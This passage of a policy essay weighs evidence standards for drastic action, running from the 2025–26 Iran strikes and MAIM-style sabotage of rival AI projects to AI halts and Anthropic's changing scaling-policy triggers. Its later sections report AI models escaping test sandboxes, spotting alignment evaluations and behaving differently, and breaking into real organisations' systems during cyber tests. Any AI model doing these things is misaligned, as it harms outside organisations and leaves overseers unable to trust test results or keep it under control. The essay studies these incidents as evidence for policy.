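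When a senator asked whether the intelligence agencies had judged the nuclear threat imminent, Gabbard replied that only the president could decide what was imminent. Jacobson (2026) asked specialists about this claim in *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats. Is that true?* One of them, Stephen Marrin, who teaches intelligence analysis, said the agencies were "absolutely" responsible for judging how imminent a threat is. A president may overrule their judgement, but if they never make one, nobody can later check whether the president's claim matched the agencies' view.

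The administration also gave reasons that had little to do with a bomb. The White House said Trump had "strong and compelling evidence" that Iran would attack the United States first. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said that Israel was about to strike, that Iran would respond by attacking American forces, and that the United States acted to reduce its casualties. If Rubio was right, the danger to those troops was imminent, but only because an ally was about to start the war, and the United States could have tried to persuade Israel to wait.

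The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026), which strongly opposes the war, cites Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA. He said on 2 March that inspectors saw no "structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons", and the next day he answered "no" when asked whether Iran had been days or weeks from a bomb. The association also argues that the United States gave up on talks too early. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said on 27 February a deal was within reach, and more meetings were due the following week. An American official involved in the talks said Iran had not been serious. The attack ended the talks, so neither claim can now be tested.

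### What the bombing achieved

Before June 2025, American agencies thought Iran could probably build a bomb within three to six months of deciding to. After the strikes, they estimated nine months to a year. The Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* reports that the later estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two months of the new war. All the sources for these figures were anonymous.

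The first campaign therefore added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb, and the second added nothing that the agencies could detect. The estimates start from the day Iran decides to build one, so the first campaign could have delayed a bomb by more than six months. If Iran never decides to build one, the delay could be indefinite, but in that case the threat was smaller than the attackers believed.

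The second campaign may have changed little because American forces mostly attacked conventional weapons, military industry and Iran's leaders. Few nuclear targets remained that bombs could reach. According to the Arms Control Association, General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, told Congress after the 2025 strikes that the uranium stores at Isfahan were too deep for even the largest American bomb. American forces had attacked the tunnel entrances instead.

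Some experts think the agencies underestimate the damage. David Albright, a former UN inspector, argues that Israel's killing of Iran's leading nuclear scientists has made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Rubio says the destruction of Iran's air defences will make it harder for Iran to protect its nuclear sites if it rushes to build a weapon. In October 2026, Grossi told the UN Security Council that inspectors had seen no repairs or rebuilding at any of the damaged sites since June 2025 (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026).

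But his statement covers only the sites that inspectors know about. In November the IAEA still could not say where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It also had not been able to check Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% since the bombing began, although its guidelines call for monthly checks. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refused to discuss inspections while Trump was threatening further attacks. Iran may be using the threats as an excuse, but before the attacks the agency at least knew how much uranium Iran had.

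The strikes therefore probably reduced what Iran can do quickly, but they also made it harder to know what Iran is doing. A government that later fears a hidden plant will have worse evidence than it had in 2025, and may read the lack of evidence as a sign of concealment, as analysts of Iraq did.

It is too early to say whether Iran now wants a bomb more than it did. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that in July 2026 American analysts judged the strikes unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position. A truce in April and an interim deal in June failed to end the war. By early December, the United States was blockading Iran's ports, Iran was threatening to stop the whole region's oil exports, and Trump had said he no longer needed an agreement, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

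The White House's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) quotes a promise that the war would "guarantee Iran can never obtain a nuclear weapon". Nine months later, the material for about ten bombs was still unaccounted for. The war had not succeeded by that standard, although it had greatly damaged Iran's navy and missile industry, as it also aimed to do.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A threat has an advantage over a strike because it can work without being carried out. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang apply this idea to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side could start a nuclear war and survive.

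The argument begins with a state whose rival is close to building AI far more powerful than anyone else's. If the rival keeps control of the AI, it can dominate the state, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Because its survival is at risk either way, the state will disable the project rather than wait. Each government knows the others would do this, so none has much to gain from a bid for dominance.

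The state could start by spying, then secretly tamper with the rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present this partly as a prediction of what governments will do anyway, but they also recommend ways to make the stand-off more stable.

A state must detect a rival's AI project before it can sabotage it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the stand-off would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to disrupt it. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, and they may not show an improved training method at all. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of noticing a rival's project in time and a 50% chance of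 then stopping it. The project would have a 70% chance of going ahead, and a government that expects it to bring world dominance might accept those odds.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that spies can learn a great deal, and that rivals could agree to inspections, with AI systems doing some of the checking so that neither side gives away its secrets. That would help, but MAIM depends on rivals being open with each other, and the threat of attack gives them a reason to hide, as Iran's refusal to discuss inspections suggests. Inspectors who found a country's most important data centre would also know the best target to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles while threatening each other with nuclear weapons, but each had enough missiles to survive a first strike. A country with a few large data centres might not feel as secure.

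The two sides also need to agree about which projects are too dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". A leader who thinks advanced AI is just another useful technology may cross a rival's red line without knowing it exists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to spell out in advance which projects they regard as destabilising and how they would respond. They put the most stress on projects in which AI systems improve AI with little human help. But a company can get there gradually by giving AI slightly more of its research each month, so two honest observers could disagree about whether it has crossed the line.

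If two governments disagree about where the line is, one may see an attack as enforcement while the other sees it as the start of a war. *Against racing to AGI* counts the risk of escalation, possibly to nuclear war, as a disadvantage of MAIM, but concedes that an unrestrained race would carry that risk too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer the objection in the same way. They think an all-out American project to build superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation and could end in the death of everyone. They suggest building data centres far from cities to limit the damage from an attack.

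MAIM should be compared with a race rather than with peace. The comparison favours MAIM only if the threat of attack usually prevents the project. If states often have to carry out the threat, MAIM could add a series of attacks to the race.

Even a stable stand-off might not last. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that chips and training methods will keep improving, so a project that now needs an enormous data centre could later run in one that is much easier to hide. It also says several years of deterrence could make advanced AI more likely to have goals its builders did not intend. Each side would want systems that strongly favoured it and policed its rivals, which is a poor starting point for AI that everyone can trust.

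Sabotage could also fail as the strikes at Isfahan did, where the uranium stores survived. An attack on a data centre destroys chips that are slow to replace, but the engineers can keep working, and the company can keep copies of its code and model weights elsewhere. Secretly corrupting a training run may be no safer, because the damaged model might behave less predictably without being any less powerful. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the sabotage of the German, Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes as precedents. Germany never built a bomb, though sabotage was only one reason. Iran went on to enrich uranium to 60%, and North Korea has nuclear weapons.

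MAIM may well make governments hesitate before they announce a bid for dominance. But a government that ordered an attack would need something much stronger, a reliable prospect of stopping the bid.

### Work that moves abroad

A halt can fail if developers continue their work elsewhere. Suppose a group of countries does 80% of the world's frontier AI development and stops all of it, at a cost of 1 against a possible loss of 100. The table shows what happens if a quarter of the halted work moves to countries outside the group, assuming danger is proportional to the amount of work.

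| What happens to the halted work | Share of the danger removed | Probability needed to justify the halt |
|---|---|---|
| None of it moves | 80% | 1.25% |
| A quarter moves and is as dangerous as before | 60% | 1.7% |
| A quarter moves and is twice as dangerous | 40% | 2.5% |
| A quarter moves and is five times as dangerous | None; the danger grows by 20% | No probability is high enough |

The work might become more dangerous if it moves, because the new host has weaker rules or because developers hiding from one government share less with everyone. With these figures, the halt makes things worse only if moving makes the work more than four times as dangerous. Supporters can therefore accept that some work would move and still defend the halt, but they have to take the added danger into account.

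If a single project can cause the catastrophe, the delay from a halt depends on how far behind the best remaining project is, so the amount of work may be the wrong thing to measure. A halt in the leading country might then delay the catastrophe by about a year if its nearest rival is a year behind. The delay could be longer, since rivals that copy the leader will slow down when there is nothing new to copy, or shorter if the rival sees a chance to take the lead and spends more.

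Researchers can move abroad fairly easily, but large data centres can't, and they need chips and electricity that are hard to find quickly. A government can slow the movement further by restricting chip exports. But this also gives other countries a stronger reason to make their own chips, which would weaken the next halt.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a moratorium that nobody can verify, because each government would suspect the others of cheating and would have a reason to cheat first. Inspectors could look for the large numbers of chips and heavy electricity use that frontier training requires. They would then have to determine whether the chips were being used for training, since a halt on training would still let companies run the models they already have.

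Enforcing a halt gets harder with time. If better methods halve the number of chips needed for a given model every year, a run that takes 80,000 chips at the start of a halt will take 10,000 after three years. Inspectors who could find every site with 80,000 chips might miss many with 10,000. A long halt would therefore need either increasingly intrusive inspections or some restriction on research into better methods. Such a restriction would be very hard to enforce because the research may involve only a few people and modest computers.

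Nuclear inspectors have an easier job in one respect, because they can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, while copying an AI model leaves the original intact. But they still lost track of Iran's stockpile once Iran stopped letting them in. A halt that relies on inspections works only as long as governments accept them. A refusal may be the first sign of cheating or only a response to a threat.

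### The jump at the end, and the benefits lost

If chips and training methods improve during a halt, companies can make unusually rapid progress when it ends. Suppose that each year, improvements double the amount of training a given budget can buy. After a three-year halt, the first new model could use eight times as much training as the last one before the halt. Without the halt, society would have seen models with two and four times as much training first, and could have learned from their faults.

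The jump is a weaker objection than it may seem. The jump would normally take AI no further than it would have got without the halt, and researchers would have had three more years to work on safety. Progress would probably also slow during the halt, because developers discover some methods only by training large models, and investors would buy fewer chips for a product nobody could build. But researchers may learn little about the safety of systems they can't study, in which case the halt would only delay the danger and make it arrive more suddenly.

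A government could soften the jump by ending the halt in stages, for instance by allowing training runs to double in size every six months. That would cost more than a sudden return to the previous trend, because the benefits of AI would take longer to recover. Suppose each year of progress adds $100 billion to the yearly benefits. A three-year halt then costs $100 billion in the first year, $200 billion in the second and $300 billion in the third, or $600 billion in all if AI catches up at once. If AI catches up in equal steps over three years, society loses another $200 billion and then $100 billion, for a total of $900 billion. If AI never catches up, the loss continues at $300 billion a year.

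Some of the benefits lost in a halt would have reduced other dangers. More capable AI might have helped to detect new diseases or repair insecure software, for example. A halt may therefore reduce the total danger by less than it reduces the danger from AI.

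## Setting in advance what evidence will trigger action

Halting AI development costs so much that a government will want good evidence of danger first, and that evidence may arrive too late. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. A government can ease it by naming a trigger in advance, an observable finding that will set off an agreed action. The government then acts only if the finding appears, and doesn't lose months arguing about what to do.

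Setting a trigger in advance works only if somebody looks for the triggering evidence and has tests good enough to detect it. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be after release.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before taking "highly committal" measures against it. California Governor Gavin Newsom reasoned similarly when he vetoed an AI safety bill that year. Their position makes sense for expensive measures, which waste the most if the danger isn't real.

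Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a demand for evidence can block the rules that would produce that evidence. Companies hold much of the evidence about their own models and choose what to release. In 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

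Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible flaw, an opposing lawyer could later use the email to persuade a jury. If a regulator won't require such records until someone produces evidence of danger, it may wait a long time for that evidence.

A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before breaking apart on its tenth in 1986. Even if each flight had a 7% chance of disaster, nine safe flights would be slightly more likely than not, so the record was weak evidence of safety.

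Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They report that five of the 2024 paper's seventeen authors had industry affiliations that the paper did not disclose. Those affiliations are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't show a mistake in it. The historical cases are also hand-picked. Tobacco was dangerous, but a company facing a false accusation would also ask for more evidence.

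Ranking the measures by how burdensome they are removes much of the disagreement. Casper and colleagues distinguish process regulation, which governs how developers work (for example, a duty to document safety tests), from substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems (for example, a ban on releasing certain models). They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules improve understanding.

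Bommasani and his co-authors apply their high standard of evidence only to highly committal policy. They also call for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that these proposals give regulators no particular role.

Casper and colleagues list fifteen process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they counted nine as fully adopted in the European Union and one in the United States. That September, Governor Newsom signed California's disclosure law, which would produce empirical evidence. He had earlier rejected a stricter, more burdensome bill because it lacked such evidence.

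The two sides can still disagree about measures in the middle of the ranking. Outside testing, for example, is nominally a process rule, but it restricts a company's actions if the company can't release a model until the testers finish. Casper and colleagues respond to complaints about the burden by noting that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, but that doesn't address the burden on small developers.

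Opponents also fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that it could do so only by giving people persuasive evidence. That reply is convincing only if officials weigh the evidence fairly, rather than treating ambiguous documents as proof, as analysts of Iraq's weapons did.

### How an if-then commitment works

Process rules produce evidence but leave open what anyone will do about it. An if-then commitment settles that in advance by requiring a developer to have certain safeguards in place if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

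A useful trigger has to come before the harm, so AI companies mostly choose a capability of the model. One trigger in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

The response should fit the way the harm would happen. Users might trick a public model into helping them, or someone might steal the model's weights and run it without safeguards. The policy therefore pairs this trigger with filters that block dangerous requests and with security against theft.

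The developer also has to test early enough to prepare the response. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between a model that passed its safety tests and the trigger. It measured the buffer in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, Anthropic's illustrative rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If AI doubled the pace of progress, the buffer would last about five months. A year-long laboratory study would then end well after developers had trained models beyond the trigger.

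In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer because it thought the science of testing was too immature for anyone to predict confidently how large the buffer should be.

### Danger shown, or danger not ruled out

A commitment must also specify how sure the testers have to be. A developer can promise to act when tests show that a model is dangerous, or to act unless tests show that it isn't. The two promises lead to the same decision when the results are clear and to opposite decisions when they are ambiguous.

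Under the threshold formula, precautions with little downside are worth taking even when the danger is very unlikely. An ambiguous test result will rarely make the danger unlikely enough to skip them, so a developer should take them unless it can rule the danger out. Going to war, by contrast, requires positive evidence of the danger.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had "not yet determined" whether they were necessary, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that it could not establish was far enough below the level that triggered them. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model didn't need them.

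The safeguards included filters that check requests and answers for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. A model's weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

Early action is easiest to defend in a case like this. The filters needed only moderate extra computing, and Anthropic could remove the safeguards if later tests showed the model did not need them. Its engineers also got to practise using the safeguards before they were certain to be needed. If the model was harmless, the safeguards only wasted some electricity and blocked some legitimate questions from biologists.

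The same standard of proof would be ruinous if it triggered an expensive response. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models do well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A law that halted AI development until someone ruled out biological danger would keep it halted for as long as the tests stayed this poor.

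Ambiguous evidence also makes it harder to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a trigger, the evidence would convince other companies and governments to act too, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened its case. A company may adopt safeguards on suspicion, but its rivals will want a better reason before they accept the same burden.

### Triggers that move

A company that sets its own triggers can also change them. On 14 May 2025, days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard no longer required the company to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders, or from any employee working under a foreign state's control. Anthropic reasoned that a biological attack was more likely to come from users who got around the filters than from one of the few employees able to steal a model.

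That may well be right, but the argument would have been more convincing a year earlier, when no release depended on it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum the day of the launch, accused the company of loosening its promises.

The trigger for AI that automates AI research has changed more often.

| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
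| October 2024 | Added a trigger for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Split it into a lower trigger (doing an entry-level researcher's work) and a higher one (dramatically speeding up progress) |
| 10 February 2026 | Judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower trigger, but found this increasingly hard to rule out |
| 24 February 2026 | Removed the lower trigger, and defined the higher one as fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
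| April 2026 | Specified that AI capabilities overall must advance twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| July 2026 | Specified that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI tools |

In early February 2026, Anthropic conceded that ruling out the lower trigger required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it removed that trigger. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic replaced part of this obligation. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for each model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and its new policy requires regular risk reports covering its models.

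The July revision shows how much the trigger's wording matters. Suppose that progress without AI tools would have fallen to 40% of its earlier pace, and that the tools bring it back to 100%. AI would then account for more than half of all progress without setting off the trigger. Anthropic argues that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate, and says it wants to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. But a doubling in speed takes time to observe, so the trigger will give early warning only if Anthropic acts when it expects a doubling. Its policy allows this, but the decision again depends on judgement.

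The biggest change was to the promise behind all the triggers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but it dropped this commitment in the February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to delay mainly when it has a clear lead in highly capable AI, or when all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Some of the stronger measures it had planned are now recommendations for the whole industry.

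Williams and Freund were dismayed by the change at first, partly because a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger. They came to see the new policy more favourably because a footnote in the old one already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor pressed ahead without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a trigger, since admitting it would have had such serious consequences for the company. They prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody would keep, but they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing risk reports as Anthropic does.

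Their argument is sound within limits, but it shows a weakness of voluntary triggers. Anthropic carried out the response it could manage alone. It withdrew its promise of the other, which required action by more than one company, before any model had met the trigger. A government can reduce this difficulty by binding every company in its territory at once, but someone must still certify that a trigger has been met.

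Companies also revise triggers for good reasons. Anthropic added some in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 it gave an internal oversight body the power to call in outside reviewers. A company that revises its triggers because it has learned something will sometimes find that an old one was too lax, and will make many of its changes when no release is near. A legislature could guard against changes made for bad reasons by applying a revised trigger only to models whose training has not yet begun.

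Vague wording lets a company loosen a trigger without revising it. Anthropic came to see lists of required controls as "overly rigid", so its recommendations now ask developers for a "strong argument" that catastrophe won't become significantly more likely. The company acknowledges that developers may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment.

Precise rules can also fail, because tests chosen years ahead may miss a new danger or be triggered by a harmless ability. But outsiders can tell more easily when a company breaks a precise rule than when it fails to meet a general standard, such as a requirement to provide a strong argument. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, which it then extended to six months. A policy can get some of the advantages of both approaches by combining a general standard with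 a named test for the next model and a stated response if the result is unclear.

### What a clean test result is worth

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of whether models respect limits, which Anthropic now runs before it releases a model. The model gets a routine task inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks it can reach. The testers weaken the sandbox and leave something outside it that would help with the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones had.

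In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated its risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the model was also less prone to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests.

Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety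 tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, too.

Testers can't assume that a model behaves the same way when it suspects a test as when it doesn't. It may do so, and a well-trained model may behave well whether or not anyone is watching. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no misbehaviour. If the model acts the same way in tests and in real use, they can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. If only the 40 scenarios in which it didn't suspect a test are informative, that limit rises to about 7%.

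Even those 40 may be less informative than they look, because a model might suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or compare how often a model misbehaves when its output does and doesn't mention that it may be in a test. They can also monitor the model in ordinary use, usually by having another AI model review its actions and written reasoning. But AISI finds that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are also weakening.

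A model's failure on a test is still informative, because a model that misbehaves while suspecting a test may well misbehave in real use too. A developer that has promised to act when tests show danger will therefore still act sometimes, but probably not often enough. A developer that has promised to act unless tests rule danger out will have to act more and more often, because passing a test no longer rules out much. That is tolerable when the action is a minor safeguard, but for anything as disruptive as a halt, the people who set the trigger will need evidence from outside the test.

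### Warnings that set off no trigger

Some of that evidence arrived in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, and had then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

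Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records. In August it found some records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. In all four cases, the model had been given to understand that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

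The false briefing makes these four cases weaker evidence that the models would knowingly attack real targets. The cases are much better evidence that a mistake in a test can expose outsiders to harm, and that a careful company can overlook such a mistake for seven months.

AISI had its own incident on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest tests of this kind. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), over the next two months it tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests, then resumed most of them. AISI didn't need proof of a coming catastrophe to act, because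 a short pause does little harm, although it delays evidence about the next models.

Besides changing how it runs its tests, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 put that risk at "low rather than very low", which Anthropic attributed to greater uncertainty after the incidents. The triggers in its scaling policy mostly concern what models can do. A break-in at a real organisation doesn't set off any of them, and none of them attaches a new safeguard to the change in rating.

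Governments had not responded to earlier warnings as Anthropic had hoped. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that federal action on safety was proving to be "a long-term project" and was not following naturally as models became more capable. By December Congress had several bills before it, but legislators who introduce a bill after a warning must still argue about the response while the danger may be growing.

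A law could name events as triggers alongside capabilities. For example, if a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, the developer might have to suspend that kind of test and let outsiders examine the records before resuming it. Legislators who disagree about the chance of extinction could still agree to this. An inspector could also confirm a break-in far more easily than a claim that AI had doubled the pace of research.

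## Deciding who judges the evidence

Even when a law's triggers are set in advance, somebody has to decide whether the evidence meets them. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that Anthropic then blocked all users from both models, and that the government gave the public no explanation. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, whether the controls on Fable were wise depends on whom one believes about the seriousness of the flaw that prompted them.

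Neither side was well placed to settle that question. Anthropic wanted to sell its models, and the administration was already in a dispute with the company, which the Defense Department had designated a supply chain risk. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* notes that a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

People who read the evidence honestly can also want different decisions because they would bear different shares of the costs. In the earlier example, a halt that cost society 1 and halved the risk of losing 100 was worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe was above 2%. A company that would bear half the cost of the halt but only 1% of the loss from a catastrophe has no selfish reason to support the halt unless the catastrophe is certain. A campaign group that would bear the same 1% of the loss but only a thousandth of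 the halt's cost has a selfish reason to support it above 0.2%.

### Making both sides answer for their claims

Lee doubted that strict conditions could make preventive war safe, because biased governments would decide whether they had met those conditions. In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2004) propose making governments answer to others for that decision.

Under their scheme, a state that wants to use force preventively must first present its evidence to the UN Security Council. It must also sign a contract with a diverse group of states and agree to let an impartial body review the action afterwards. The reviewers check whether the state used proportionate force, and whether its earlier statements and those of states that opposed the action were accurate. Either side can face sanctions, depending on the findings. If the Security Council blocks the proposal, the state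 can take its case to a coalition of democratic states with its own rules for holding members to account.

Suppose a government would gain 10 from a war whether or not the threat is real, but would face a penalty of 30 if reviewers found that it wasn't. It should propose the war only if it thinks the threat is more than 67% likely to be real. Another government would gain 5 by opposing the war, perhaps because it trades with the target, but would face a penalty of 20 if the threat proved real. It should oppose the war only if it thinks the threat is less than 25% likely to be real. Without penalties, each government would argue for whatever suited it. But the penalties also give governments whose estimates fall between 25% and 67% a reason to keep quiet, so the Council might hear less from those that are most unsure.

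A powerful state might sign the contract and then refuse to pay. Buchanan and Keohane suggest holding its money in escrow, as the United States and Iran did in the agreements that ended their hostage crisis in 1981. A permanent member of the Council might veto the review. The Council could prevent this by agreeing beforehand to treat votes on the reviewers and their report as procedural, because no member can veto a procedural decision.

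States might accept these terms if approval brought them help with the costs. Other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved, but the United States was paying more than 80% of the cost of the Iraq war, which the Council had not approved.

The coalition of democracies is a riskier part of the plan. Buchanan and Keohane quote the political scientist I. L. Claude, who compared the veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit" because it stops the Council from acting when great powers sharply disagree. The coalition would let a state bypass the veto, which could be disastrous if the objecting power were willing to fight to defend the target.

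Collecting evidence and hearing objections also takes time. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge that waiting can do harm. In their example, Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but would have lost less by stopping it in 1936.

Under the scheme, if reviewers had found the invasion of Iraq unjustified, they could have severely limited the occupying powers' authority to make decisions there. The Bush administration would have known this before it made its claims about weapons.

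Lee (2005) objects in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* that Buchanan and Keohane fail to show how a state can be liable to be attacked when its aggression is only expected. Careful procedures make false alarms less likely, but they don't give anyone a right to kill soldiers who have done nothing wrong.

Buchanan and Keohane's original essay suggests a reply to Lee's objection. It cites the criminal law on conspiracy and on inchoate offences, such as attempted murder, which courts punish even if nobody suffers the intended harm. People who plan a murder together have already done something wrong, and by the same reasoning, a government preparing an unjust attack has too. This reply works well for leaders who have begun preparations, but it doesn't cover their conscripts or a government that might only later decide to attack. Lee's objection has much less force against a regulator who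 suspends an AI model, because a suspension kills nobody.

### Persuading people who share your aims

Dipert doesn't think a state needs the Security Council's approval for a war, but he proposes that, as an informal check, it should try to persuade numerous like-minded nations, preferably ones with their own intelligence services. Because these nations are friendly, the state can't easily dismiss their doubts as hostility. If it can't convince them of the facts, or of the principle on which it wants to act, that strongly suggests it has not met the evidence threshold.

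Dipert thought the United States probably passed this test on Iraq because Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland supported it, though he counted the opposition of France, Russia, Germany and Mexico as evidence against it. But he also thought the case about biological and nuclear weapons almost certainly fell short of the threshold. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the evidence is good enough. Allies often share intelligence, so several governments may be repeating the same mistake.

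Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and a competent reviewer would accept it 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. If four out of five independent reviewers accept the claim, the probability that it is true rises to about 84%. If all five accept it but four are only repeating the fifth, the probability is 67%. If only two of five independent reviewers accept it, the probability falls to about 13%.

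Disagreement counts against the claim in this example because most reviewers would accept it if it were true. Experts on AI disagree about the risk of extinction, and four months of discussion in the 2022 forecasting tournament hardly changed their minds. But they might disagree just as much if the danger were real, because nobody has observed a comparable event. If reviewers would accept a claim 50% of the time when it is true and 45% of the time when it is false, the same two-to-three split lowers its probability only from 50% to 48%.

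The division among experts is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small, but much better evidence that nobody has the near-certainty Dipert requires for a preventive war. Likewise, if a developer can't persuade independent experts that its model is safe, it hasn't shown that it is. Independent teams can make more progress on narrower questions, such as whether a particular model helps novices make a pathogen, because they can run the same experiment.

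The choice of people to persuade also matters. A safety organisation can easily convince other safety organisations, as a company can its investors. Agreement means more when it comes from people who would lose by it. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower frontier development after unreleased models had escaped their sandboxes and attempted cyberattacks. Their agreement is significant because these companies compete with one another, have their own evidence, and could lose sales if development slowed. However, a slowdown could also protect the leading companies from competitors trying to catch up.

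### Who has to prove what

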